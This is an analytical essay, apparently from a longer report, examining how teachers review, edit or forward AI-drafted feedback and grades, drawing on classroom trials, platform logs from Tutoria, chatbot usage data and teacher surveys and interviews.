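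The difference in overlap may have the same cause. If comments that used a draft scored 0.87 in both groups, and other comments scored 0.27 in both, the group averages would be the reported 0.76 and 0.51, even though neither group edited more heavily than the other.

Graduate assistants may have rated the drafts lower because they had higher standards, or because they knew the material well enough to get less from a draft. They may also have graded different kinds of answers, since the researchers didn't assign questions to assistants at random. Assistants gave drafts an average rating of 3.51 on answers with mistakes and 2.85 on correct ones, so if the undergraduates graded harder questions, they would have seen more of the kind of draft that assistants rated higher. With seven people in one group and four in the other, a couple of generous raters could also produce much of the gap.

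Less reassuringly, graduate assistants may have sent drafts they thought were mediocre because the alternative was no comment at all. That could be reasonable, since a mediocre comment may still help a student, but it could also mean they didn't think the comment was worth improving. Separate ratings for the drafts they sent and the drafts they ignored would help show whether this happened.

### Use of the drafts over a semester

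Assistants used the drafts in 59.75% of their comments on the first homework. Use peaked at 78% on the second and was down to 33.78% by the fourth. As a share of all the drafts shown, though, use fell from each homework to the next.

| Homework | Answers with a comment, no draft shown | Answers with a comment, draft shown | Share of comments that used the draft | Share of drafts used | Average draft rating |
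|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 3.38 |
| Second | 18% | 25% | 78% | 20% | 3.08 |
| Third | 24% | 36% | 43% | 15% | 2.84 |
| Fourth | 8% | 20% | 34% | 7% | 2.76 |

The first version of the paper gave the first homework's rating as 3.80 in the text and 3.38 in the table. The October 2026 revision corrects the text to 3.38, so ratings fell by less than the original text suggested.

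Comments on answers without drafts also fell, from 40% to 8%, so part of the decline had nothing to do with the AI. Some assistants mentioned growing workloads and other commitments. The homeworks also covered different material, and assistants may have had less to say about some questions. But at least one assistant stopped reading the drafts, and the falling ratings suggest that others found them less worthwhile.

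Assistants kept reading at least some drafts late in the course. They had second thoughts about the grade in 5.1% of cases on the first homework, 6.3% on the third, and 3.1% on the fourth.

Showing a draft also continued to increase the number of comments. On the fourth homework, assistants commented on 74 of the 361 answers with drafts, about 46 more than the 28 or so expected at the rate for answers without drafts. But they said they had used the draft in only 25 comments. Perhaps seeing a draft prompted some of them to write their own comment. They may also have used drafts without reporting it. The average overlap on that homework was 0.62, which is high if assistants wrote two-thirds of the comments without using the draft.

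The comment box started empty, so when assistants lost interest, students got no comment rather than a draft that nobody had read. But students also missed good comments, and by the fourth homework, most answers got no comment.

### What the timer measured

After grading, assistants spent 14.4 seconds per answer when they saw a draft, compared with 3.8 seconds when they didn't. The estimated difference of 10.6 seconds (*p* = 0.012) adds up to about four hours over all 1,410 drafts.

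The difference was probably smaller most of the time. It was just under six seconds on the first, second and fourth homeworks, but nearly 25 seconds on the third, with a very large margin of error. One screen left open for about an hour and a half could explain the larger difference. Without such an interval, the difference for the whole course would be about six seconds.

The timer ran only from the click on "Done Grading" to the start of the survey, so it also seems to have missed much of the work on comments written without a draft. Those comments averaged about 116 characters but only 8.3 seconds of logged time, and few people can type that fast. Assistants probably wrote or pasted many of them while grading. Some of the extra time logged with drafts may therefore be work that they would otherwise have done shortly before the timer started.

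The trial did not find that drafts saved time per character. Assistants took an estimated 0.29 seconds longer per character with a draft, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 seconds less to 0.97 seconds more. On the first two homeworks, they took about half as long per character when they had a draft. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether drafts make each comment quicker to produce, and it found no evidence that they reduced the assistants' total work.

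### Does careful review rule out saving time?

FeedbackWriter didn't save time either. Lu and colleagues timed each essay from the assistant's first logged action to her last, so their figure includes much of the grading as well as the commenting.

Both tools left the decision about each comment to a person, and both trials let assistants choose how much feedback to give. The assistants gave more, so careful review may not be the only thing that used up any time the AI saved. The Michigan assistants had long wanted to give more feedback, but said they usually had no time for praise or for questions that lead a student towards an answer. Some who had used the tool on the first essay tried to write in the same style without it on the second, but couldn't do so regularly.

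In the Princeton course there was also little writing time to save. Suppose that without AI, an assistant comments on a share *s* of the answers. A draft saves her *w* seconds of writing on each of those, but she spends *k* seconds reading and checking a draft on every answer. If she sends the same number of comments as before, she saves time only when

*s* × *w* > *k*

Without drafts, the Princeton assistants commented on 22% of answers, so checking a draft for every answer could save time only if writing a comment took more than four and a half times as long as checking a draft. On the fourth homework, when they commented on 8%, writing had to take about 13 times as long. Neither trial tested teachers who must comment on every essay. Such a teacher could review every draft and still save time if checking a draft took less time than writing a comment, and if she didn't use the time saved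 to write longer comments.

A tool could also save checking time by showing drafts only for answers that the assistant has marked down. About three-quarters of the drafts at Princeton were for answers without mistakes, and assistants used roughly one in ten of those. But assistants would then no longer see drafts for answers they had wrongly marked as correct, which is where the drafts helped catch errors.

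Larger savings require people to leave some of the AI's work unread. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), which describes a platform for grading handwritten science and mathematics work, uses a formula to estimate that the tool saves 40% to 80% of the time, rather than measuring the whole job with and without it. The formula assumes that instructors review every grade in which the AI has low confidence and the roughly 5% of high-confidence grades that may still be wrong. It counts no time for the high-confidence grades that are right, so the percentage saved is the share of answers that nobody checks. But an instructor can't know in advance which high-confidence grades are wrong, so she would have to check the correct ones too to find every error.

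## What the logs of a deployed tool show

Both trials followed eleven teaching assistants through a single course. In March 2026, researchers published an analysis of records from Tutoria, a Brazilian platform for marking written answers, covering 1,349 AI drafts handled by 117 teachers. Most of the drafts were feedback on short answers. GPT-4 wrote the earlier drafts, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the later ones.

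### How Tutoria produces a draft

Tutoria existed before its language model was added. Neto (2023), in *Tutoria*, describes an earlier version in which teachers wrote all the feedback themselves. A teacher selected a passage in a student's answer, tagged it as a particular mistake or strength, and wrote a message to go with the tag. When another student wrote something similar, the software suggested the same tag. If the teacher accepted it, that student got the message the teacher had already written for that tag.

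In the online computing course that Neto used to test the suggestions, an instructor put 275 tags on 207 answers but used only 25 different tags, so each tag's message went to eleven answers on average. The instructor had to decide each time whether the message applied, but didn't have to check its wording again. A language model can write a new message for every answer, which makes the feedback more personal but gives the teacher a new text to check each time.

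In the version of Tutoria with a language model, the teacher first tags the answer as right, partly right or wrong, and the model drafts feedback based on that tag. She can then edit the draft or send it unchanged. A teacher who sends it unchanged has therefore still judged the student's answer, but she may have done so quickly and without thinking about what to tell the student.

Tutoria's drafts are also less useful as a second opinion, because the model starts from the teacher's own verdict. If she tags a wrong answer as right, the model will probably write praise to match, which gives her little reason to look again. At Princeton, the model wasn't given the grade, so its drafts sometimes pointed out mistakes that the assistant had missed.

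### Four drafts in five went out unchanged

Teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts exactly as written and edited the other 300 or so. The 22% edit rate is close to the 18% in the Michigan trial, but the Michigan assistants had already left out most of the drafts they were offered. According to Lu and colleagues, about a quarter of the comments the assistants sent came from neither an AI draft nor a past comment.

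The researchers who analysed Tutoria's logs argue that a model's unedited output matters more than many evaluators assume. Developers who expect teachers to correct a model's biases or long-winded explanations will underestimate how many of these flaws reach students. This argument holds whether or not the teachers read the drafts, since students received the same text either way.

The researchers also suggest that teachers divided the work sensibly with the tool, in line with the idea of hybrid adaptivity, and stepped in when a draft didn't meet their expectations. Their evidence for this is weaker, because a teacher who had stopped checking the drafts would leave the same record as one who checked them and saw no reason to step in.

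In an earlier experiment, *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested the platform with 65 instructors in higher education. It reported that AI feedback helped them give detailed, personalised feedback in less time, a more encouraging result on time than in either American trial. The log analysis cites the same experiment as evidence that instructors often forward AI feedback with little intervention. This light review may explain the time saved, since the Michigan assistants spent much of their time checking and editing suggestions. But short answers are quicker to check than essays, so instructors could have saved time on typing and still reviewed every draft.

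### Who edited and who didn't

Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a draft, while about a tenth edited more than two-thirds of their drafts. The overall edit rate of 22% therefore describes few of the teachers well.

Some of this spread may be due to chance. Teachers averaged only 11.5 drafts each, and a few teachers supplied many of the drafts, so most must have had fewer than that. If everyone had the same 22% chance of editing any draft, a teacher with three drafts would have a 47% chance of editing none, and a teacher with eleven would have a 6% chance. Some of the 57 may therefore have been occasional users who happened to get drafts they liked. Likewise, someone who edited three drafts out of four would appear to be a heavy editor.

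The few teachers with many drafts also strongly affect the overall edit rate. Suppose one teacher had sent 200 drafts and edited none. Excluding her would raise the edit rate from 22% to 26%. Comparing only teachers with at least 20 drafts would better show how much their habits differ.

The researchers suggest that teachers' beliefs, their schools' expectations and time constraints may explain the differences, but they couldn't test this with the logs. The subject and the quality of the drafts could matter too. A teacher whose questions had one clear answer may have received better drafts.

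### What teachers changed

The drafts that teachers edited were slightly longer than the others, averaging 48 words compared with 42. Most edits shortened the draft and kept most of its meaning. The researchers conclude that wordiness itself prompts teachers to edit.

Six extra words take about a second and a half to read, so the length alone is unlikely to have bothered many teachers. Longer drafts may contain more explanation, and teachers were more likely to edit drafts with a lot of explanation. The researchers sorted 833 of the drafts into two main types. Corrective feedback is mainly about what the student got right or wrong, while high-information feedback also includes reasons or suggestions for improvement.

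| Type of draft | Drafts | Edited | Share edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 452 | 71 | 16% |
| High-information | 381 | 106 | 28% |

(The paper's discussion section says that unedited drafts were more often high-information, and that more than half of the teachers never edited. The counts in its results contradict both statements.)

Of the 177 edited drafts, 106 were high-information before editing and 85 afterwards. Thirteen ended up as little more than praise or a warning. The researchers would have to compare drafts of the same length but different types to find out whether teachers objected to the length or to the explanations.

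Deleting a sentence is also the easiest edit. A teacher who isn't sure an explanation is right can remove it faster than she can check it. This spares the student a possible error but may also remove the part of the comment that would have helped most. The researchers see a similar trade-off, since a shorter comment is easier to take in but gives less support.

Individual edits can be more informative. One draft congratulated the student on a correct statement, and the teacher replaced it with a comment that the answer was generic and incomplete. She must have disagreed with the draft's verdict, although the draft may have followed from her own first tag. Another teacher kept the verdict that an answer was correct but added a warning about possible plagiarism. A third rewrote an English draft in Brazilian Portuguese. The log counts all three as edits, although anyone would notice the wrong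 language without reading the student's answer.

Similarity in meaning between a draft and its edited version is a poor measure of how much the edit mattered. Changing "correct" to "partly correct" adds one word and keeps the topic the same, but it gives the student a different verdict. A teacher could also cut a draft in half without removing anything the student needed to know.

### What the records leave out

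The logs don't record how long teachers spent reading the drafts, whether the drafts were right, or why teachers changed them or left them alone. The researchers acknowledge that teachers may have sent a draft unchanged because they were short of time, had their own plans for the student, or found editing too much trouble.

Experts could fill the second gap without a new trial by comparing a random sample of the unchanged drafts with the students' answers. If they found no errors in 300 drafts, the error rate among unchanged drafts would almost certainly be below about 1%, and sending so many unchanged would look reasonable. If they found 30, roughly one unchanged draft in ten would have misled a student. Either result would be better evidence about the feedback students received than the 77.8% is.

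The records also combine experiments with ordinary classroom use. In an experiment, a teacher may edit more carefully because she knows researchers will look at her work, or less carefully if no real student is waiting for it. Separate edit rates for the two settings would show whether the setting affected editing. Because the platform changed models, the researchers also can't say whether teachers found one model's drafts better than the other's. They say they would need an experiment that kept the model and its instructions constant to find out.

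Feedback on short answers is easier for teachers to review than feedback on essays. A 42-word feedback draft takes about ten seconds to read, and the teacher has usually just looked at the student's answer to tag it. Teachers with 600-word essays might check less than Tutoria's teachers did, though they might also edit more if the feedback drafts were longer.

### Delegating grading to a chatbot

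Many teachers paste student work into a general chatbot instead of using a marking platform. Anthropic (2025) analysed about 74,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from May and June 2025 to see how university staff used it. It selected accounts with higher education email addresses, then used an automated tool to find conversations about educators' work, such as writing a syllabus or grading an assignment.

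Developing teaching materials accounted for 57% of the conversations and assessing students for 7%, or about 5,200. But people were more likely to delegate grading than any other task except managing finances and fundraising. In 48.9% of grading conversations, they mostly had Claude do the task directly instead of working on it together. The share was 65% for finances and fundraising, and 22.6% for university teaching and classroom instruction, which includes creating practice problems.

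The 48.9% may overstate how far people delegated grading itself, because Anthropic's category includes "maintaining student records" as well as evaluating academic performance. People might hand over routine record-keeping more readily than judging an essay. Separate figures for feedback, marks and records would show whether they did.

Anthropic calls the level of delegation in grading concerning. It also surveyed 22 staff at Northeastern University in the United States who had adopted AI early, and they rated AI least effective at grading. One had tried using a language model to grade papers and found the results "simply not good enough". The people surveyed were not the people in the logs, so the survey doesn't show that staff delegated grading while believing that AI was bad at it. Those who believed this may not have used AI for grading.

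A chatbot's logs also end earlier in the process than Tutoria's, which include both the draft and the text the teacher sent. Anthropic has only the conversation, but a professor may copy Claude's comments into a document, check them against the essay and rewrite half of them there. She may also discuss a comment with Claude at length without going back to the student's work. Anthropic says it isn't clear how far Claude's responses affected the final grades and feedback.

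Anthropic's filter kept only about 1.5% of the conversations from higher education addresses, and the sample didn't include schoolteachers. May and June are the end of the academic year at many universities, when staff may have more grading and less time to do it. The figures are weak evidence of how people use the much stronger models available since then.

### Predicting which drafts teachers will edit

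If teachers are going to read only some drafts, a tool could try to choose which ones. The Tutoria study tested a first step towards this by training several models to predict whether a teacher would edit a draft, based on its text alone.

The best model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that if one draft that a teacher edited and one that she didn't are picked at random, the model gives the edited draft the higher score 75% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. The confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing.

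The model's predictions were right for 82% of drafts, only slightly better than the 78% or so that it would have got right by predicting "no edit" every time. The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which is the average of the model's accuracy on edited drafts and its accuracy on unedited ones. Together, these figures imply that the model identified about a third of the edited drafts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others.

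So if teachers would edit 22 of 100 drafts, the model would flag about 11 drafts, including seven or eight of those 22, and miss the other 14 or 15. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but teachers would then have more drafts to read.

Even if the model predicted edits perfectly, it would not reliably identify errors. It learned from teachers' edits, and teachers often edited drafts because they were too long. It also learned from teachers who never edited anything. If some of them sent drafts unread, the errors they missed counted as good feedback in the training data. The model also never sees the student's work, so it can't detect that a short, fluent comment is false, like the praise for "clear chronology" in the history essay.

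Choosing which drafts to review by predicted edits helps catch errors only to the extent that teachers edit drafts because they are wrong. If edits and errors were unrelated, reading the tenth of drafts with the highest predicted-edit scores would find about a tenth of the errors, the same as reading a random tenth. The researchers could test whether high-scoring drafts contain more errors by having experts check a sample of them and a sample of low-scoring ones.

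Predicting teachers' edits could be more useful for improving the drafts. The researchers suggest adapting the tool to each teacher's earlier edits, so that someone who always cuts the last sentence would get shorter drafts. That would save the teacher some work, but it might also remove a chance to notice mistakes, because a teacher who opens a comment to trim it has to read at least some of it.

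### Having another model check the draft

Another approach is to check drafts for errors directly. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested language models as reviewers of AI feedback. Unlike the model trained on Tutoria's logs, the reviewing model is given the assignment and the student's work as well as the feedback. In their proposed system, feedback that fails the review is rewritten before the student sees it.

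The reviewer scores feedback on 16 criteria. Six concern its content, such as whether it is specific and identifies weaknesses, and seven concern what kind of help it gives. The last three are yes-or-no checks for hallucinations, where the feedback misreads the assignment or the student's work, contradicts itself, or gets facts wrong.

Qian and colleagues tested the reviewers against human scores. Three researchers with experience of AI feedback scored 200 messages that eight language models had written about university computing assignments. The student submissions were synthetic imitations of real ones. The best reviewer overall was a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 100 of the scored messages. It matched the human scores 79.8% of the time, compared with an average of 78.3% for the human scorers. The human figure is a rough benchmark because it comes from just 16 messages,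 which all three researchers had scored before they discussed their disagreements.

The trained reviewer did clearly worse than the human scorers on hallucinations, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.36 compared with their average of 0.70. Its accuracy was 81%, but always answering "no" would have scored about 79% because most of the right answers were "no".

Qian and colleagues report accuracy, kappa and F1 (a score that reflects both misses and false alarms) for each reviewer, so we can also work out how many hallucinations each one missed. The shares below are the ones that fit all three figures, assuming F1 is an average over the "yes" and "no" answers.

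| Reviewer | Hallucinations caught | False alarms, as a share of "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with instructions only | 8% | under 1% |
| o3-pro with examples in its instructions | 32% | about 0% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on human scores | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on scores with explanations | 74% | 39% |

The reviewer with the best overall agreement therefore missed about 60% of the hallucinations that people had found. The one that caught the most hallucinations also raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement was much lower. Which reviewer is better depends on what happens to flagged feedback. False alarms do little harm if the tool only has the model generate another draft, but they add to a teacher's work if she has to look at each one.

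The o3-pro figures may be too favourable. When the human scorers judged hallucinations, they could look at suggestions from o3 and o3-pro, which Qian and colleagues then tested as reviewers. The scorers didn't have to follow the suggestions, but in the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 appeared far more accurate when the people who set the right answers had seen its suggestions.

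A screen that misses this much can also make the feedback look safer than it is. Qian and colleagues used their trained reviewer to compare feedback from ten models, including the eight whose messages people had scored. It found a hallucination in about 4% of those eight models' messages, while the human scores imply that at least a fifth of the messages in the test contained one. The two sets of messages covered different submissions, and half of those in the larger comparison were real, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

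Human scorers tended to give similar scores on related points, perhaps because a good overall impression affected all of them. The model scored each point more separately, so a kind and well-written comment was less likely to get credit for accuracy too. But Qian and colleagues warn that separate scoring also makes the model less suited to judging whether the parts of a comment work together.

### Would teachers check less behind a screen?

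Screening the feedback with another model could make teachers less attentive. If they believe the model has already removed the errors, they have less reason to look for any it missed. Qian and colleagues couldn't study this because no teachers took part and no students received the feedback.

A simple calculation shows how much attention a school could afford to lose. Let *s* be the share of errors that the screen stops, *d* the share that the teacher catches without a screen, and *d*′ the share of the remaining errors that she catches once the screen is in place. Fewer errors reach students if

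(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*′) < 1 − *d*

Suppose the screen stops 40% of errors and the teacher used to catch half. In a batch of drafts with 20 errors, ten used to reach students. The screen now stops eight and leaves twelve. If she checks as well as before, six get through, but if she stops checking, all twelve do. She has to catch at least one in six of the remaining errors for students to receive no more errors than before.

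For a teacher who caught only 30% of the errors before, the same screen would help even if she stopped checking, because 12 errors would reach students instead of 14. A screen is therefore most likely to help where teachers already check little, and it can do harm where they check well.

The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which the calculation does not account for. A screen might catch a comment that contradicts itself but miss one that praises a plausible account with events in the wrong order. Asking for a new draft whenever one fails could make this worse, since the model may reword a false claim until it passes instead of correcting it.

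Qian and colleagues recommend regular human audits and clear rules for sending doubtful feedback to a person. An audit would have to include drafts that passed the screen, because checking only flagged drafts would reveal the screen's false alarms but not the problems it missed.

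## What teachers say in surveys and interviews

A log can show that a teacher sent a draft unchanged, but not whether she checked it against the student's work. Researchers can ask teachers directly, but nobody seems to have asked a representative sample whether they check AI feedback before sending it, or how often they edit it. Pollsters have asked teachers about AI many times since 2023, mostly about how often they use it and how much time it saves them. Interviewers have come closer to these questions, but with small groups of teachers, many of whom had never used a feedback tool with their own classes.

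### How many teachers use AI for marking

The clearest figures come from the United States. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a project with the Walton Family Foundation, surveyed 2,232 public school teachers from a nationally representative panel between 18 March and 11 April 2025. Sixty percent had used an AI tool for their work that school year. Sixteen percent said they used AI "to grade and/or provide feedback on assignments or assessments" at least once a month, and 75% said they never did. By comparison, 37% used AI at least monthly to prepare to teach.

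Teachers' use of AI for any part of their work has grown quickly. RAND, an American research organisation, found that a quarter of English, mathematics and science teachers used it for planning or teaching in 2023–24. The 2026 figures depend heavily on who was surveyed. In June, NPR/Ipsos (2026) found that 62% of American schoolteachers had used AI to help with their work. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) covers a poll by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, of 11,500 teachers and other school staff worldwide. The 80% includes the 22% who had tried AI only once or twice. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) reports 94%, but for a single school district.

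Marking was among the less common uses of AI in the last two surveys. Only 4% of TPT's respondents cited grading, far below Gallup's 16%. The shares that THE Journal lists for different uses add up to 85%, so respondents may have named only their main use, which would help explain the gap. In the single-district survey, educators used AI less for grading, feedback and analysing student work than for planning lessons or communicating with parents.

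Teachers seem willing to use AI for some of what they write about students. In Teacher Tapp, a daily survey of teachers in England, 41% used AI for letters to parents and 39% for school reports by autumn 2025, and only 12% had never used it for school work (Wespieser, 2026, *From novelty to normal*). Teacher Tapp questions more than 11,000 teachers a day and reweights their answers to match the national workforce (Wespieser, *AI spy*).

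Because few teachers use AI for marking, the ones who do may be unusual. They may trust it more than their colleagues do, or have more marking. The edit rates in Tutoria's logs come from teachers like these, and may be different when a school asks everyone to use the same tool.

In a newer Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers, run from 9 February to 2 March 2026, 58% had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, not even a conversation with colleagues (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). Among those who had received some, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI for grading, 10% said it discouraged them, and 54% said it did neither. This means about 15% of all teachers were encouraged and 4% were discouraged. These figures cover only whether teachers were encouraged to use AI, so they would not show whether a school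 also required teachers to read every AI draft.

### Hours saved, by teachers' own estimate

American teachers who used AI at least weekly in 2025 estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, and monthly users estimated 2.9. These savings are large compared with the roughly four hours a week teachers typically spend on marking, but they cover much more than marking.

Gallup asked teachers about six tasks, including making worksheets, doing administrative work, and grading or giving feedback. For each task they used AI for at least monthly, teachers said whether AI saved time, made no difference or took longer, and estimated the weekly hours saved or added to the nearest half hour. Gallup removed the most extreme answers, subtracted the added time from the time saved, and summed the results for the six tasks. It did not report hours for grading separately.

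Adding up estimates of time saved on separate tasks can inflate the total, as it did in the OECD's survey. The figure was much lower in a UK survey covered by Bett Brasil, the Brazilian branch of an education technology fair. Regular users most often said they saved one or two hours a week, which they typically spent on other work.

People can also be wrong about whether they saved time. Some of the Michigan teaching assistants felt they graded faster with FeedbackWriter, but the tool's logs showed no clear time saving.

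Even an accurate estimate would leave open where the time came from. For marking, the weekly saving is

*S* = *w* + *r* − *k*

where *w* is the time the teacher no longer spends writing comments, *r* is the time she no longer spends reading student work, and *k* is the time she spends checking the AI drafts.

Teachers may report saving more time with a feedback tool because they check less. Suppose three teachers each spent four hours a week on marking, with two and a half hours for reading and judging the work and one and a half for writing comments. A tool now writes the comments. The first teacher still reads all the work and spends half an hour checking the drafts, so she saves one hour. The second reads half the work and spends a quarter of an hour checking only those drafts, so she saves two and a half hours. The third sends every draft without reading it or the student's work, and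 saves nearly four hours. In a survey, their average saving would be about two and a half hours. That average would rise if the first teacher stopped checking, so a school that judged the tool by time saved would rate it more highly when teachers checked less.

Gallup also found that 57% of teachers who used AI for grading and feedback thought it improved the quality of that work, while 27% saw no real change. About 16% said it made the work worse, the highest such share for any of the nine tasks in the survey. Those teachers had presumably read enough of the drafts to be disappointed. The 57% figure is harder to interpret, since a teacher could form a good opinion of a tool early in the school year and keep it without reading much of what the tool wrote later.

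Teachers who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them 6.0 hours in schools with an AI policy and 5.6 hours in schools without one. If the policies required careful review, we might expect teachers in schools with a policy to save less time, but Gallup did not ask what the policies contained.

### Nineteen teachers try an AI grader

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of schoolteachers using a grading tool. It covers a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI in Washington state. The platform can write a rubric, score student work against it and draft comments. In this co-design study, teachers helped to shape the tool while using it and met the researchers every week. Nineteen of them tried the grading feature with students in grades 8 to 12 (roughly 13 to 18 years old).

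Each teacher was to set two assessments that fitted her normal teaching. She could have the platform write the rubric, and she could choose whether students submitted only once or saw the AI's feedback straight away and resubmitted their work. Students who saw the feedback straight away received it before the teacher had approved it, as they would with auto-return. At the end, the teacher reviewed the AI's feedback and returned her own comments and grades.

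The logs cover 58 assessments in 33 classrooms, with 936 pieces of work. In the median classroom, the AI graded 92.2% of the work that students handed in. Students could start the AI grading themselves, and a score on the platform did not have to become the student's grade, so this figure may overstate how much grading teachers delegated. On average, only 8.7% of students submitted their work more than once. The platform also recorded whether teachers used it to return feedback, which would have shown more about their part in the process, but Tian and colleagues report neither that figure nor an edit rate.

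Thirteen of the teachers filled in a survey about the tool, and Tian and colleagues weighted the answers so that each teacher counted equally. Fifty-seven percent found the feedback clear and useful to students, teachers or both. Another 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. Eighteen percent of 13 teachers is only two or three people, but they must have read at least some of the drafts closely enough to find mistakes.

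The teachers were more easily satisfied with the rubrics. Over 60% used an AI-written rubric, most after minor changes, and none reported a major change. Tian and colleagues take these changes as a sign that teachers were unwilling to accept AI material without review. That may be right, but a teacher can also make a minor change without thinking hard about the whole rubric. It would be useful to know what the changes were.

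In discussions and interviews, teachers preferred the AI's comments to its scores. A marine biology teacher found that the tool marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. Another said that it took off points "for things not in the rubric". Teachers can easily catch these errors by checking the score against the rubric. Wrong comments are much harder to notice, which may partly explain why the teachers had more confidence in the comments.

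Student complaints revealed some errors. An English teacher's eleventh-graders could not understand why their comments were so positive when their scores were low, and asked whether the grades were right. Tian and colleagues describe this as students pushing teachers to take an active part. Such complaints are a safeguard, but they work best for errors that make the feedback look inconsistent or unfair to the student. The student whose history essay earned praise for its "clear chronology" would have no reason to complain.

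### What teachers expect before they start

Two other studies asked teachers about tools they had barely used. In early 2024, Doyle and colleagues recruited 12 teachers from nine English schools, deliberately looking for people with little experience of AI. The teachers had an average of 16 years in the job. Each received a link to a demonstration tool at least a day before a 45-minute online interview, but four had not opened it by then and saw a demonstration instead. The teachers' answers are therefore predictions about a tool much weaker than current ones.

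Two secondary teachers predicted that they would check everything, so they doubted that the tool would save much time. One said, "I think I would end up going back over and reading their essays anyway."

A third secondary teacher, who had over 120 students in Year 7 (11- and 12-year-olds), expected the opposite. The teacher said there was no time to go through every test and expected to become too reliant on the tool if it worked well at first. This closely matches what Parasuraman and Manzey's theory predicts for a busy person using a reliable system. Other teachers worried mainly about their colleagues. One feared "a generation of lazy teachers", and another thought new teachers who depended on AI would never develop their own professional judgment.

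If that fear is justified, review would become less effective over time, because teachers who have seldom judged essays themselves will find fewer of the errors in a draft. But one primary teacher suggested that a tool could show someone who has just moved to a new year group what to expect of pupils that age. A teacher new to the year group would also be less able to notice when the tool's standards were too high or too low. Everyone in the study had taught for at least eight years, so it includes no views from new teachers.

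The English teachers also read student work to learn about their students. One said that without reading it, they would never come across the piece of writing or the example that gave them something to talk about with a student, and another expected to learn less about students' "quirks". The cost model leaves out this benefit, which is just as large when every draft is correct.

The second study, *Teacher-GenAI Collaboration to Enhance Formative Feedback*, concerns Learny, the AI assistant on the Norwegian platform Learnlab. Kleveland, Giannakos and colleagues presented the study at a workshop in March 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes Learny. The comment box on the feedback page starts empty. The teacher clicks a button to generate a draft, edits it in the box and posts it to the student.

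Unusually, each Learny draft includes a request that the teacher make changes based on her professional opinion. The request comes after the curriculum goals and before the student's strengths and what to improve. Unless the platform removes it automatically, a teacher who posts the draft unchanged will send the request to the student, who can then tell that the teacher probably didn't read the draft. This deliberate friction makes skipping the draft embarrassing, but the teacher can avoid the embarrassment by deleting one line. If every teacher did so, Learny's edit rate would be 100%, whether or not anyone had read the rest.

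Kleveland and colleagues showed Learny to 31 teachers, 25 of whom answered open questions in writing. Twenty-two had little or no experience using such AI in teaching. Fourteen expected it to save time, and one hoped to use that time to discuss feedback with students. Ten said they would need training, and 13 said they would need practice. Some worried that AI feedback would be worse than their own. The answers provide a good deal of evidence about what would persuade these teachers to try Learny, but very little about how they would treat its drafts.

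### Reasons to use a tool and reasons to check it

A teacher can be willing to use a tool without being willing to check its work, so the table separates the two, though researchers often discuss them together as matters of trust. The Michigan entry refers to the interviews in which five teaching assistants described how they graded.

| What matters to teachers | Where it comes up | What it mostly affects |
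|---|---|---|
| Length of the drafts | Tian and colleagues: students found the comments too much, and a teacher wanted to set a limit | Using the tool |
| Fit with the rubric | Tian and colleagues: wrong point totals and criteria the teacher hadn't set | Both |
| Switching between screens | Michigan interviews: too many browser tabs | Both |
| Number of platforms | Kleveland and colleagues: one more system to learn | Using the tool |
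| Ease of editing | Tian and colleagues: unsuitable comments have to be redone | Using the tool |
| Tone | Tian and colleagues: comments don't sound like the teacher | Editing, with or without checking |
| Knowledge of the pupil | Doyle and colleagues: only the teacher knows what this pupil needs | Checking |
| Accountability | Doyle and colleagues, Tian and colleagues: feedback and grades are the teacher's responsibility | Checking |
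| Training | Kleveland and colleagues, Gallup: teachers want it and most haven't had it | Using the tool |

Most of the items a designer could easily change affect whether teachers use the tool. A company that listened to these teachers would make its drafts shorter, match them to the rubric and write them in a more natural tone. Teachers would probably like these drafts, and students might too. But teachers would also have fewer reasons to open and change them, so the improvements could reduce review unless the drafts also became more accurate.

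Teachers can rewrite AI feedback to change its tone without checking whether it is accurate. A tenth-grade English teacher in the Colleague AI pilot pasted the tool's feedback into the platform's chat and asked for "one paragraph in teacher voice". The student received a comment that shared hardly a sentence with the draft. A log would record a heavy edit, but the teacher could have made it without reading the student's work. The chat model could also have added new mistakes.

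Teachers' knowledge of their pupils is a better reason for them to check. A secondary teacher in England said she would have to read a draft to see whether it focused on what she wanted for that particular student. A special school teacher said some pupils are very upset by negative marks on paper. A draft can therefore be completely accurate but still unsuitable for the pupil. An expert comparing the drafts with the essays would miss this kind of problem, as would a second model that hadn't been told about the pupil.

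Tian and colleagues sorted teachers' remarks into categories and counted them, and found surprisingly few about accountability. Teachers stressed in ten remarks that a teacher should verify or revise AI grading, but only one remark was about a teacher feeling responsible for doing so herself. Difficulties with setting up assessments and rubrics came up 29 times. The counts partly reflect what the researchers asked about, and a few teachers could have made most of the remarks. Still, they suggest that teachers who support oversight in principle may be thinking about other things when they mark.

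In Gallup's 2025 survey, 68% of the teachers had received no AI training from their school or district that year. Teachers were more likely to have taught themselves. It's not clear that training would make them check AI feedback more, since studies in other fields have had mixed results on whether it reduces automation bias. A course on writing prompts could even make them check less, if it gave them more confidence in the drafts but no practice in finding errors.

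### Comparing what teachers say with what they do

Tian and colleagues conclude that teachers did not treat the AI's output as final. They base this on what teachers said in surveys, interviews and weekly discussions with the research team, and they acknowledge that they didn't observe any classrooms. The teachers were also volunteers. An engineering teacher who compared the tool to a new teaching assistant said, "I still review and make final grading decisions." That may be true, but anyone talking to researchers about grading would be reluctant to say otherwise.

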